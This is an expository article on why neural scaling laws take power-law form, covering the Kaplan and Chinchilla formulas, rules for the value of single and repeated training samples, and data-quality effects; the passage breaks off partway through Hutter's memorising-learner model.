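# Why neural scaling laws are power laws: explanations at the level of the single sample and the search for an axiom

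## What the scaling laws say and what they leave out

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to its number of parameters (adjustable weights), the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Over wide ranges, the error falls roughly as a power of each of these quantities, reliably enough that developers use the formulas to plan large training runs. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the curve should be a power law rather than some other falling curve, but they have not agreed on one. Part of the difficulty is that the standard formulas describe the total error at the end of a training run and leave out the individual training examples that reduced it.

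### Loss, floor and exponent

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.3 nats. A model that gave the same probability to all 50,257 tokens of a typical vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Without further qualification, "the loss", L, means the average loss per token on text that the model did not see in training, also called the cross-entropy per token.

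No model can bring L down to zero, because text is only partly predictable. After "she put the keys on the", several words are possible, and often nothing earlier in the text settles which one follows. The loss that would remain with unlimited data and unlimited parameters is the irreducible loss E, or floor. Whatever lies above the floor, L − E, is the excess loss, the part that more data or a larger model can remove. Writing n for the number of training samples (tokens, in a language model), the law for data is

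L(n) = E + B/n^β

where B is a constant and β is the data exponent.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling n multiplies the excess loss by 2^−β. With β = 0.1 that factor is 0.93, so each doubling of the data removes about 7% of the excess loss. With β = 0.35 it is 0.78, so each doubling removes about 22%. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 times as much data at the lower exponent and about 7 times as much at the higher one. If the curve were exponential instead, each fixed addition of data would remove the same fraction of the excess loss, so another ten billion tokens would reduce it by the same proportion late in training as early on.

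Learning curves of this kind predate large language models. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured them in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Most existing theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, with word-level language models at 0.066. Better architectures moved the curve down without making it steeper. The paper also sketched the full shape of a learning curve: a flat start where the model can do little better than guess, a power-law stretch, and a flat end where the error reaches its floor. None of the real tasks it measured had reached that floor.

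### The formula of Kaplan and colleagues

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was plentiful, the loss fell as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so that doubling the model multiplied the loss by 0.95. When the model was large enough, the loss fell as n^−0.095. For the two together they proposed

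L(N, n) = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + n_c/n]^β

where α is the exponent for parameters, and N_c and n_c are constants that change with the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The joint fit gave α = 0.076 and β = 0.103. The formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off somewhere, since the entropy of language is above zero, but they saw no sign of it in the range they could reach.

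They chose the form from three principles:

1. A different vocabulary, or a different way of cutting text into tokens, should rescale the loss by an overall factor, and the formula must allow for that.
2. As n grows without limit at fixed N, the formula must turn into the law for N alone, and likewise the other way round.
3. At very large n, the formula must have an expansion in whole powers of 1/n.

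Only the third principle involves a claim about learning. A model fits some of the accidental features of a finite training set, and the variance behind these features shrinks as 1/n. Kaplan and colleagues called this principle speculative and wrote that they would have had little confidence in it without empirical confirmation. They cared most that the formula fitted the data. It fitted well except on the smallest training sets, of about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 model updates.

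The principle has a consequence that is easy to miss. If N stays fixed while n becomes very large, the formula reduces to

L(N, n) ≈ L(N, ∞) + constant/n

so the last stretch of improvement has an exponent of 1. The shallow exponent of about 0.1 holds only as long as the shortage of data, and not the size of the model, limits the result.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a plainer expression to more than 400 training runs, with models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens:

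L(N, n) = E + A/N^α + B/n^β

It goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the same group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

The derivation compares three predictors. One is ideal and knows the true probability of every next token; its loss is the entropy of the text. Another is the best transformer that N parameters allow, with weights chosen as if all possible text were available. The last is the transformer that actually results from a single pass over n tokens. The loss of the trained model is then

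L_trained = L_ideal + (L_best − L_ideal) + (L_trained − L_best)

This holds for any learner because the intermediate terms cancel. The first bracket is the loss added by using a limited model, and the second is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

Hoffmann and colleagues introduce power laws only when they say how the brackets shrink. For the first bracket, they cite a result on two-layer networks, where the error falls as N^−1/2. For the second, they cite the convergence rate of stochastic gradient methods, which can be no better than n^−1/2, and they assume that this bracket does not depend on N. These results suggested the form of the formula, but the team left the exponents free when fitting it and obtained α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, both below 1/2, with E = 1.69.

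The numbers themselves needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the same expression again:

L(N, n) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/n^0.366

The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting routine had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, because printing β as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.285 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. So the data exponent moved from 0.28 to 0.37 with no change in the formula and no new training runs.

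With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a predicted loss of about 1.97 nats. The floor accounts for 1.817 of this, limited model size for 0.082 and limited data for 0.075. Doubling the tokens would reduce the data term by 22%, or 0.017 nats, and leave the other two terms unchanged.

At a fixed model size, the data term in the Chinchilla formula falls as n^−0.37 indefinitely, while in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues it eventually falls as 1/n. The two formulas therefore imply different values for how much late samples improve a given model. Their justifications can't settle which is right, because they concern how the total loss behaves in certain limits or how far apart whole predictors are. Both groups wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data, which requires only the total loss.

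### How well a power law fits

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tests the power-law form in several ways. The simplest is to fit each curve with both a power law plus a floor and an exponential plus a floor, each with three free constants. For loss against data, the paper reports that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. The average errors it lists for individual data sets give a wider range, from about 6 times smaller for a four-layer transformer on web text to nearly 400 times smaller for artificial sequences built from the frequencies of token pairs. For loss against parameters, the power law's error was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. These results rule out the exponential but are weaker evidence against other curves that fall slowly, such as a power law whose exponent drifts.

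The fitted exponent depends heavily on whether the fit includes the floor, E. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, without a floor and reported an exponent of 0.083. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same losses against N with and without E. Leaving E out nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times larger.

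The bias arises because the total loss L = E + B/n^β, where E is the floor, has slope −β(L − E)/L on logarithmic axes. A straight line fitted to the total loss therefore gives β multiplied by the share of the loss that is still removable. With a floor of 1.8, a current loss of 2.5 and a true exponent of 0.37, the apparent exponent is 0.10. Kaplan and colleagues found about the same value for data, but their text and training also differed from Chinchilla's in other ways, so the floor may not be the whole reason. The total loss actually follows a curve on logarithmic axes, and the familiar straight line is an approximation that works while the loss is far above the floor.

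Barkeshli and colleagues then returned to the Chinchilla data. The two-variable Chinchilla formula left a mean squared error of 4.77 × 10^−4. Fitting a separate curve for each model size, with its own floor, constant and exponent, reduced the error to 7.76 × 10^−5, about a sixth. The data exponents of these curves ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 excluding two outliers. As they acknowledge, separate curves have many more free constants and would fit better in any case, so their test on held-out runs is stronger evidence. They fitted 80% of the runs and predicted the rest, and both a small neural network and a kernel regression (a standard smoothing method) had close to half the error of the Chinchilla formula. The formula evidently misses some of the structure in the data, and an explanation that gave one exact β for every model size would predict a regularity that the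 measurements do not show.

Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted constants are sensitive to the range of data fitted, even for the Chinchilla runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed that the curve of best loss against computation bends slightly, so extrapolating from small models gives misleading forecasts for large ones. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn that the exponents need not be universal and that the functional form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. The safest description is that, over the ranges measured so far, excess loss approximately follows a power law and falls much more slowly than an exponential.

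### What the formulas leave out

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found these formulas inadequate for predicting the result of training on mixed web data. Their models learned from pairs of images and captions. Some pools of pairs were much more useful than others, but the useful pools were small, so training had to repeat them. The usual laws treat all data as uniform. Goyal and colleagues observed that such formulas abstract away the "per-sample" nature of scaling, which leaves open the question "what is the actual 'axiom' of scaling". They examine three candidates for this axiom, a rule about single samples from which the whole curve follows.

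The total curve does determine one fact about samples, their average contribution. Differentiating E + B/n^β shows that one more sample, after n others, lowers the loss by about βB/n^(β+1), or β(L − E)/n. For Chinchilla at the end of its training, this is roughly 2 × 10^−14 nats per token. But the average doesn't determine a rule for individual samples, because rules that contradict each other are compatible with it.

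Two possible rules for how much each sample reduces the loss give the same power law on one uniform pool. In the first, the nth sample removes a fraction β/n of the current excess loss, L − E. In the second, the sample count is irrelevant, and each sample removes an amount proportional to (L − E)^(1 + 1/β). The rules agree on one pool because n and the excess loss determine each other there, but they can disagree when training switches pools. Take two pools with the same floor, where the excess falls as n^−0.25 on pool A and as n^−0.5 on pool B. Ten thousand samples from A bring the excess to 0.1, and the next ten thousand come from B. If the count matters, the samples from B multiply the excess by 2^−0.5, bringing it to 0.071. If only the current loss matters, the model starts on B where 100 samples from B would have put it, and ten thousand more bring the excess to 0.010. The predictions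 differ sevenfold, even though both rules fit the learning curves from A alone and B alone equally well.

In the literature, "per sample" can refer either to how much one training sample contributes to the total loss or to how the loss on one test item changes.

Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much individual training samples contribute. They defined a sample's contribution as the loss of a model trained without it minus the loss of a model trained with it, averaged over many random training sets of the same size. In one experiment they measured this for 1,000 film reviews with a simple classifier, drawing 1,000 random training sets at each of ten sizes between 100 and 1,000. A few samples made the model worse. A review's average contribution shrank as a power of the size of the set, and fitted power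 laws accounted for almost 99% of the variation across reviews and sizes. The exponents varied by sample but were often between 1 and 1.5, which agrees with the β + 1 that the total curve implies if β is between 0 and 0.5.

Small neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier) gave similar results, on images and tables as well as text. But all of these models are tiny, and it is unknown whether single tokens behave this way when a large language model is trained. Also, if the individual power laws were exact but had different exponents, the aggregate law could only be approximate, because the samples with the smallest exponents would increasingly dominate the average as n grows, making its decline shallower.

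The total loss is an average over test items, so one can also measure the loss on each item separately. Michaud and colleagues did this for the Pythia models on about ten million tokens of test text. The average loss fell smoothly with model size, but the loss on individual tokens fell abruptly in some cases and gradually in others. Tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common, yet they contributed little to the average.

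Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual test tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of data. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped within a limited interval and settled on a lower plateau. The same token dropped at nearly the same point in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends mainly on the token rather than on chance in the optimisation. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token and took its midpoint as the time of learning. These times had a heavy-tailed distribution, with the number of tokens learned at later times falling approximately as a power law rather than exponentially. This distribution, combined with one common shape for the drop, reproduced the rate at which the total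 loss fell.

This evidence suggests that the power law describes the average loss, not the loss on individual samples. However, fitting an S-shaped curve to a noisy record picks out the largest drop, so some of the tidiness comes from the choice of curve. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a simple tool for extracting that drop. A power-law distribution of learning times also needs an explanation just as much as a power-law loss does.

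The two quantities can be related in a table with a row for each training sample, in the order of training, and a column for each test item. Each cell holds the amount by which that sample lowered the loss on that item. The average along a row is that sample's contribution, and the sum down a column is the total fall in the loss on that item. The scaling law describes only how these row averages add up from the top of the table to the bottom. The kind of axiom that Goyal and colleagues want is a statement about rows. Several of the proposed explanations start from columns instead, assuming how the loss on one item falls and then averaging over items. To derive the contribution of a training sample, they must also specify which samples lower the loss on which items.

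## A rule for one sample: three proposals

Goyal and colleagues propose several candidate axioms in an appendix to their 2024 paper. The candidates differ in whether a sample the model has seen before becomes less useful, counts as a smaller amount of data, or both. To test a candidate, they work out mathematically what happens when samples alternate between two pools, and check whether the mixture follows the same rule as each pool does alone. If it does, measurements of the separate pools are enough to predict the results of training on the mixture without doing that training.

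In their notation, y is the error and b is the utility of a pool. Utility is the data exponent with its sign reversed, b = −β, so a more negative b means more useful data. For now, we assume the error floor is zero, so y is also the excess error.

### Utility that falls with repetition

The first proposal is

dy/dn = b·y/n

where n is the number of samples processed so far. One more sample changes the error by a fraction b/n of its present value. Dividing both sides by y and multiplying by dn gives dy/y = b·dn/n. Integrating from n_1 to n_2 samples, with b constant, gives

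ln(y_2/y_1) = b·ln(n_2/n_1), or y_2 = y_1·(n_2/n_1)^b

On a single pool of fresh data this is the power law y = a·n^b, where a is the error at n = 1.

Image-caption models usually pass through the same data many times, and one complete pass is an epoch. Goyal and colleagues assume that a pool's utility stays constant within an epoch and falls by a fixed factor from each epoch to the next. In epoch k it is b·δ^(k−1), where δ is the fraction of its utility that a sample retains at each repetition. Applying the integrated rule one epoch at a time gives the error after k epochs:

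y_k = a · n_1^(b_1) · (n_2/n_1)^(b_2) · … · (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k)

Here n_j is the number of samples processed by the end of epoch j, repeats included, and b_j is the utility in that epoch.

Later epochs therefore help less because both the utility and the ratio n_j/n_(j−1) shrink. The ratio is 2 for the second epoch, 1.5 for the third and 1.33 for the fourth. It would shrink in the same way with fresh data, so only the loss of utility is due to repetition. If δ = 0.75, five epochs over a pool reduce the error as much as one epoch over a pool 2.56 times as large. Unlimited repetition would only match one epoch over a pool 2.9 times as large. These multiples do not depend on b.

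Now suppose that training alternates between two pools with utilities b_1 and b_2, starting from error y_0 after n_0 samples. A sample from the first pool multiplies the error by (1 + 1/n_0)^(b_1). The next sample, from the second pool, multiplies it by (1 + 1/(n_0 + 1))^(b_2). When n_0 is large the two denominators are almost equal, and the pair of samples multiplies the error by about

1 + (b_1 + b_2)/n_0

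Two samples from a single pool with utility b_eff would multiply it by about 1 + 2·b_eff/n_0. The two expressions match if

b_eff = (b_1 + b_2)/2

so the mixture behaves like a pool with the average utility. In epoch k the same argument gives b_eff = (b_1·δ_1^(k−1) + b_2·δ_2^(k−1))/2.

Within one epoch, the mixture follows the rule exactly as a single pool would, but over several epochs it does so only if both pools have the same δ. For example, if one pool has b = −0.18 and δ = 0.6, and the other has b = −0.10 and δ = 0.9, the mixture's utility over the first four epochs is −0.140, −0.099, −0.073 and −0.056. It retains 71% of its previous value at the first repetition, 74% at the second and 77% at the third, because the pool whose utility decays faster contributes less and less. A single pool would retain the same fraction every time. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless count the proposal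 as passing their test, since it lets utility change during training.

### Repeats that count as less data

The second proposal keeps utility fixed and discounts the number of samples instead. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to measure how much repeated text helps. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and some trained for up to 1,500 epochs.

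They assume that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction δ of the previous one. With U unique tokens, each repeated R times after the first epoch, the effective data form a geometric series:

n_eff = U·(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^R)

For small losses per repetition they approximate this by

n_eff = U + U·K·(1 − e^(−R/K)), with K = δ/(1 − δ)

and put n_eff in place of n in the Chinchilla formula. In their own example, repeated data keep 75% of their value and the model trains for five epochs. The series gives 3.05 pools' worth of fresh data and the approximation gives 3.21. After the small data exponent is applied, the two differ by only 1.8%. However often the model repeats the pool, the effective data never exceed 4 pools.

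Fitting the approximate formula to 182 runs gave K = 15.4, so a token keeps about 94% of its value at each repetition. Four epochs then count as 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and unlimited repetition counts as at most 16.4 pools of fresh data. A direct comparison at 8.7 billion parameters also showed that a few repeats do little harm. A model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

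The fitted value of δ is much less certain than these figures suggest. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of unique data. Without that second discount, the fit gives K = 2.9 instead of 15.4. With the exact series for both data and parameters, the fit explains 81% of the variance instead of 78%, but the value lost per repetition drops from 6% to about 1%. At 1%, unlimited repetition would be worth about 96 pools. All of these fits predict the total loss fairly well, but their estimates of the value of a single repeated token differ by a large factor.

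Goyal and colleagues turn the formula into a per-sample rule. A sample in epoch k adds δ^(k−1) to n_eff, and the error follows

dy/dn_eff = b·y/n_eff

with b constant throughout training. They then alternate two pools in their second epoch. One sample from each multiplies the error by about

(1 + δ_1/n_0)^(b_1) · (1 + δ_2/n_0)^(b_2) ≈ 1 + (δ_1·b_1 + δ_2·b_2)/n_0

A single pool that received the same δ_1 + δ_2 effective samples would multiply it by 1 + (δ_1 + δ_2)·b_eff/n_0. Therefore

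b_eff = (δ_1·b_1 + δ_2·b_2)/(δ_1 + δ_2)

The weights change from epoch to epoch, because the two discounts are δ_1^(k−1) and δ_2^(k−1) in epoch k. For the two pools in the earlier example, b_eff is −0.140 in the first epoch, −0.132 in the second and −0.113 in the fifth. The mixture's utility moves towards that of the pool that wears out more slowly. Goyal and colleagues reject the proposal because this contradicts its assumption that utility is constant.

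The contradiction arises only for the mixture. Each pool's own b stays fixed, as assumed, and the rule still gives a definite prediction for every sample, but a mixture cannot be treated as a pool with one constant utility. This is a real defect, since any pool of web data is itself a mixture of better and worse material, but it is a matter of degree. The first proposal also fails to keep its form over several epochs, again because repetition makes the pools less useful at different rates. Both proposals would hold if every pool had the same δ, but Goyal and colleagues tried this restriction and found that it fitted even the individual pools much worse.

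### Changing both, and when the proposals coincide

The third proposal keeps the discounted count n_eff and lets the utility of the mixture change as well. In epoch k,

b_eff = (b_1·δ_1^(k−1) + b_2·δ_2^(k−1))/(δ_1^(k−1) + δ_2^(k−1))

This is the same weighted average that contradicted the assumption of constant utility, and the third proposal makes it part of the rule. The utilities b_1 and b_2 of the separate pools do not decay. On a single pool the weights cancel, so b_eff equals b and the third proposal is identical to the second.

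Goyal and colleagues show that the third proposal can also coincide with the first. Suppose both start the second epoch from the same error and the same large count n_0, and the same δ describes a pool's loss of utility and its loss of effective data. Under the first proposal, an average sample of the mixture multiplies the error by about

1 + (δ_1·b_1 + δ_2·b_2)/(2·n_0)

Under the third, an average sample adds (δ_1 + δ_2)/2 effective samples, each with the weighted utility. Multiplying the two gives the same expression.

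The first and third proposals have the same initial slope, but they agree for only one step from a shared starting point. After that step, n has grown by a whole sample and n_eff by less than one, so the two formulas have the same numerator but different denominators. With a single pool and δ = 0.75, five epochs are equivalent to 2.56 pools of fresh data under the first proposal and 3.05 under the third. With unlimited repetition, the figures are 2.9 and 4. The 2024 paper builds its scaling law on the first proposal, which is simpler to apply to mixtures.

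### The experiment on image-caption pairs

Goyal and colleagues tested the law in practice by training CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions. They used the medium pool of DataComp, a benchmark for choosing training data, which contains 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. They ranked the pairs with T-MARS, a method that hides any text inside an image and then scores how well the image fits its caption. They then split the top 40% by rank into four pools, each with 10% of the data, or about 12.8 million pairs.

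They trained a separate model on each pool for between 2 and 10 epochs. The error y was the zero-shot error on ImageNet, which is the share of images the model misclassified without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. They repeated the analysis with average performance over 18 tasks. The fitted utility was −0.18 for the best pool, −0.10 for the worst, and −0.14 for the web data as a whole. The worse pools also lost their utility faster.

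After about four epochs, the utility of the best pool had fallen below the initial utility of the worst. It went from −0.18 to −0.10 in four repetitions, so it kept about 86% of its magnitude each time. At that stage, a new pair from the worst pool is more useful than another repetition of a pair from the best. However, if the worst pool were repeated equally often, it would still have lower utility than the best.

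Goyal and colleagues then used the fitted constants to predict how models trained on combined pools would perform. The law predicted that the top 10% of the data would be best for training runs of up to 100 million samples, counting repeats, the top 20% between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. By 100 million samples, a model restricted to the top 10% has seen each pair almost eight times. When they trained models on the combined pools, the results agreed with the predicted curves, although they had not used any combined runs in the fit. In direct comparisons, the top 10% was best at 32 million samples and the top 30% at 640 million.

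The same reversal occurred with a cruder filter, the one used to build LAION, a widely used public dataset. This filter keeps about a tenth of the pool. At 128 million samples, it raised average accuracy by 7.5% over no filtering. Beyond about 450 million samples, when a model had seen each retained pair around 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

The experiment is good evidence that the best filter depends on how long training lasts. It is weaker evidence for averaging utilities, because any rule under which repeats lose value produces a similar reversal. Doubling the pool halves the number of repeats at a given number of samples, and eventually this outweighs a drop in quality. Goyal and colleagues chose among the three proposals by algebra and did not compare how accurately each predicted the combined runs.

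The predictions also needed an extra assumption specific to CLIP. CLIP training compares each image with the captions of other images as well as its own, so a pool of N pairs offers N² comparisons. One epoch with batches of B pairs covers about N·B of them. Covering them all takes N/B epochs, so a pool twice as large takes twice as many epochs to exhaust. The law therefore multiplies the half-life of utility by the number of pools combined. Goyal and colleagues tried other powers of this number and found that proportionality fitted best. Predicting the next token involves no such comparisons, so this part of the law may not apply to language models.

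### Later measurements of repetition

All three proposals imply that repeating a sample can stop helping but can never raise the error. The utility b is negative and every discount is positive, so each sample lowers the error a little no matter how often the model has seen it. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that too many epochs can raise the loss, and removed runs where this happened from their fit.

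Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how common such harm is. They trained language models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size trained on fresh text. For some of the repeated runs, they also had a one-epoch run on the same amount of unique data, and about a quarter of these repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the one-epoch run. An effective-data formula can't represent this outcome. Its typical error across the runs was 13%, compared with 3% for a formula that counts all tokens at full value and adds a penalty for repetition.

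This penalty depended on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, so the same repeats of the same text harm a larger model more. The worth of a repeated token therefore depends on the model as well as the data, whereas a fixed δ for each pool would make it depend on the data alone. Chai and Xiong also found that repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones at four to five epochs for runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for runs at 300. With K = 15.4, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues puts this point at about 25 epochs. The two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable, because that formula attributes part of the damage to excess parameters. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, a common way of restraining the weights that makes repetition less harmful.

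One of their experiments bears on the choice between the proposals. They trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on the same billion tokens, shown the same number of times but in different orders. In one order the model went through all the text before starting again, and in another it read each portion several times in a row before moving on. Repeating portions in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, whereas shuffling the portions within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

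Under the effective-data rule, the two orders should give the same loss, because n_eff adds up to the same total. Under the rule of falling utility, repeating in a row should give a higher loss. Fresh samples have the highest utility, and early samples change the error more than late ones because the rate contains 1/n. Repeating in a row puts many low-utility samples early and delays fresh ones until n is large. The measured direction therefore favours the first proposal over the second. It does not confirm the first proposal's mechanism, because a model may also overfit each portion while repeating it, and none of the three proposals includes overfitting.

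### Whether one exponent can measure quality

In the rule dy/dn = b·y/n, b is the only constant that describes the data, since the coefficient a of the power law has dropped out. Oddly, the rule therefore assigns the same utility to a clean pool and to a pool in which half the pairs are blank and have no effect on the model. The error on the half-blank pool is a·(n/2)^b, which has the same exponent as the error on the clean pool but a larger coefficient.

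Suppose a model is trained on n_0 clean samples and then on n_0 samples from the half-blank pool. It has seen 1.5·n_0 useful samples, so with b = −0.18 its error should have fallen by 7% since the switch. The rule gives a fall of 12%, as if every sample had been useful. The effective-data rule can handle this case by counting each sample from the half-blank pool as half a sample.

Goyal and colleagues fitted their law with one value of a for all pools, so any difference in quality had to appear in b, in how fast a pool lost value with repetition, or in the floor. If two pools have the same floor but different b, their curves meet only at n = 1. The better pool therefore stays better at every later point while the data are fresh, and only repetition can reverse the order.

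Measurements on language models do not support this restriction. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on these versions and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each version. The coefficients, the exponents and the floor all changed. In one series, the data exponent fell from 0.23 after the first filter to 0.16 after further filters and the removal of exact duplicates. The coefficient also fell, from 1,537 to 157, and at 100 billion tokens the fitted data term was lower for the cleaner text, at about 2.7 against 4.5. Measuring utility by the exponent alone would rank the cleaner text as less useful.

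Steeper exponents generally came with larger coefficients, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. Some of this may be an artefact of the fitting, since a larger coefficient can offset an overestimated exponent. Several fitted floors were between 0.05 and 0.5, far below the 1.8 from the Chinchilla data, which also suggests that the runs did not determine the constants separately. The crossings between the fitted curves are harder to dismiss as an artefact, because they concern the loss itself. Ardalani and colleagues found that the version with the lowest loss often changed with scale.

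The same thing happens with individual samples. Under the first proposal, the effects of fresh samples from two pools at the same n are always in the ratio b_1/b_2. Covert and colleagues tested whether a sample that is valuable in a small training set remains so in a large one. They selected the 20 images that should help most when added to a set of 100. Adding them to 100 images raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for images chosen at random. Adding them to 1,000 images raised it by 0.05 points, compared with 0.04 for random images and 0.17 for images selected for that larger size. The order of usefulness changed even though no samples were repeated. On two data sets with two classes each, samples far from the boundary between the classes tended to lose their value fastest, presumably because a few samples are enough to learn roughly where the boundary lies.

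### The power law restated

Even for a single uniform pool, the first proposal doesn't explain why the learning curve should be a power law, because it assumes one. The rule can be written as d(ln y)/d(ln n) = b, and a curve with a constant slope on logarithmic axes is by definition a power law.

The argument also runs the other way. Assume only that multiplying n by any factor s multiplies the error by some factor g(s), which does not depend on n:

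y(s·n) = g(s)·y(n)

Differentiating both sides with respect to s and then setting s = 1 gives n·dy/dn = g′(1)·y, which is the proposed rule with b = g′(1). The rule, the power law and the absence of any special scale in n are therefore equivalent. Goyal and colleagues describe the rule as the derivative of the usual scaling law.

An axiom about learning would have to explain the factor 1/n. If each sample removed a constant fraction of the error, the curve would be exponential. Under the rule, the fraction is instead inversely proportional to the number of samples already seen, so the millionth sample removes a thousandth of the fraction that the thousandth sample removed.

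The rule also needs a correction as soon as the error has a floor. Goyal and colleagues start from the curve y = a·n^b + d, where d is the floor. As before, the derivative of such a curve contains only the excess:

dy/dn = b·(y − d)/n

They print b·y/n instead, and add d back in the final formula for the error after several epochs. That formula is sound if y in the rate rule means the excess error. Read literally, the rule would let the error fall below the floor towards zero. At Chinchilla's size and amount of data, only 0.075 of the 1.97 nats of total loss depend on the amount of data, so using the total in place of the excess would overstate the effect of one more token by a factor of about 26. In a mixture, two pools may lead to different floors, and the rule does not determine which one to subtract.

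### A rule without a clock

The rate rule uses the count n to measure how far training has progressed, but n has no clear starting value for a model with an unknown history. Suppose a developer downloads a pretrained model and trains it on a million fresh samples with b = −0.18. For the same model and samples, the rule predicts that the excess error will fall by 12% if the count starts at one million, but by 0.02% if it starts at one billion.

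A training step changes the weights by an amount that depends on their current values, the sample and the optimiser's settings, but not directly on n, the number of samples that produced those weights. Developers do usually reduce the step size on a schedule, which ties it to n. But they choose the schedule to suit the planned length of the run, and they can restart it when a pretrained model moves to new data. In the power law itself, n therefore has to stand in for something about the state of the model.

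The simplest candidate is the excess error, which can replace n entirely. Write x for the excess, so that x = a·n^(−β) on a single pool. Solving for the count gives n = (a/x)^(1/β). Substituting this into dx/dn = −β·x/n gives

dx/dn = −c·x^(1 + 1/β), with c = β·a^(−1/β)

The rate now depends only on how well the model is doing. Integrating from a starting excess x_0 over m further samples gives

x = (x_0^(−1/β) + c·m/β)^(−β)

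The starting excess x_0 replaces the missing count of samples seen. The model improves as if it had already seen (a/x_0)^(1/β) samples from the current pool, whatever it actually trained on. This form also handles the half-blank pool correctly, because c depends on the coefficient a. Diluting a pool by half halves c, so each sample reduces the excess by half as much.

The forms with and without a clock are the two rules from the earlier example with pools A and B, which agree on a single pool but gave excess losses of 0.071 and 0.010 after training switched from A to B. They also respond differently to the test of alternating samples. For two pools, the average rate without a clock is

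dx/dn = −(1/2)·[c_1·x^(1 + 1/β_1) + c_2·x^(1 + 1/β_2)]

If the exponents are equal, the mixture follows the same rule with the average of c_1 and c_2. If they differ, the mixture has no single exponent. As the excess falls, the pool with the larger β accounts for a growing share of the progress, and the mixture's exponent approaches that larger value instead of the average. The rule without a clock fails by the standard that Goyal and colleagues apply. But a mixture of power laws need not be a power law, so preserving the form makes prediction more convenient but is not evidence that a rule is true.

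In the form without a clock, the rate depends only on the excess x. For β = 0.37, the rate is proportional to x raised to the power 3.7, so halving the excess makes each further sample about 13 times less effective. For β = 0.1, the power is 11 and the factor is about 2,000. The rule does not explain why the rate falls so steeply.

The rule also assumes that a single number is enough to describe the model. Two language models can have the same average loss even though one predicts prose well and the other predicts code well. A sample of code will usually improve the first model more than the second, but the rule gives both the same improvement. A rule that distinguishes them has to track the loss on each kind of test item separately, and the average loss may then follow a curve with a different shape from that of any single item.

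## Many items, each learned exponentially, averaged into a power law

Tracking the loss on each kind of item separately requires an assumption about how a training sample of one kind affects the loss on the others. The simplest assumption is that it has no effect. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses this case for a learner that only memorises. The expected error on each item then falls exponentially, but the average error can still follow a power law.

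Hutter wanted the simplest possible model with a data exponent β below 1/2. Models with a fixed number of parameters do not have such small exponents, because once the data far outnumber the parameters, the excess loss falls at the usual statistical rate of n^−1/2 or n^−1, depending on the type of loss. Hutter therefore conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can capture completely.

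### The memorising learner

Suppose there is an infinite list of items, such as words to classify. Each draw is item k with probability p_k, independently of earlier draws, and each item always has the same label. The learner stores every labelled item it sees in a table. When tested on an item, it looks up the label and makes an error if the item isn't in the table.

After n samples, item k is still missing from the table with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The next draw produces an error on item k if item k comes up and is missing, so the expected error is

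x(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

where the sum runs over all items. The labels are certain, so the floor is zero and x is also the excess error.

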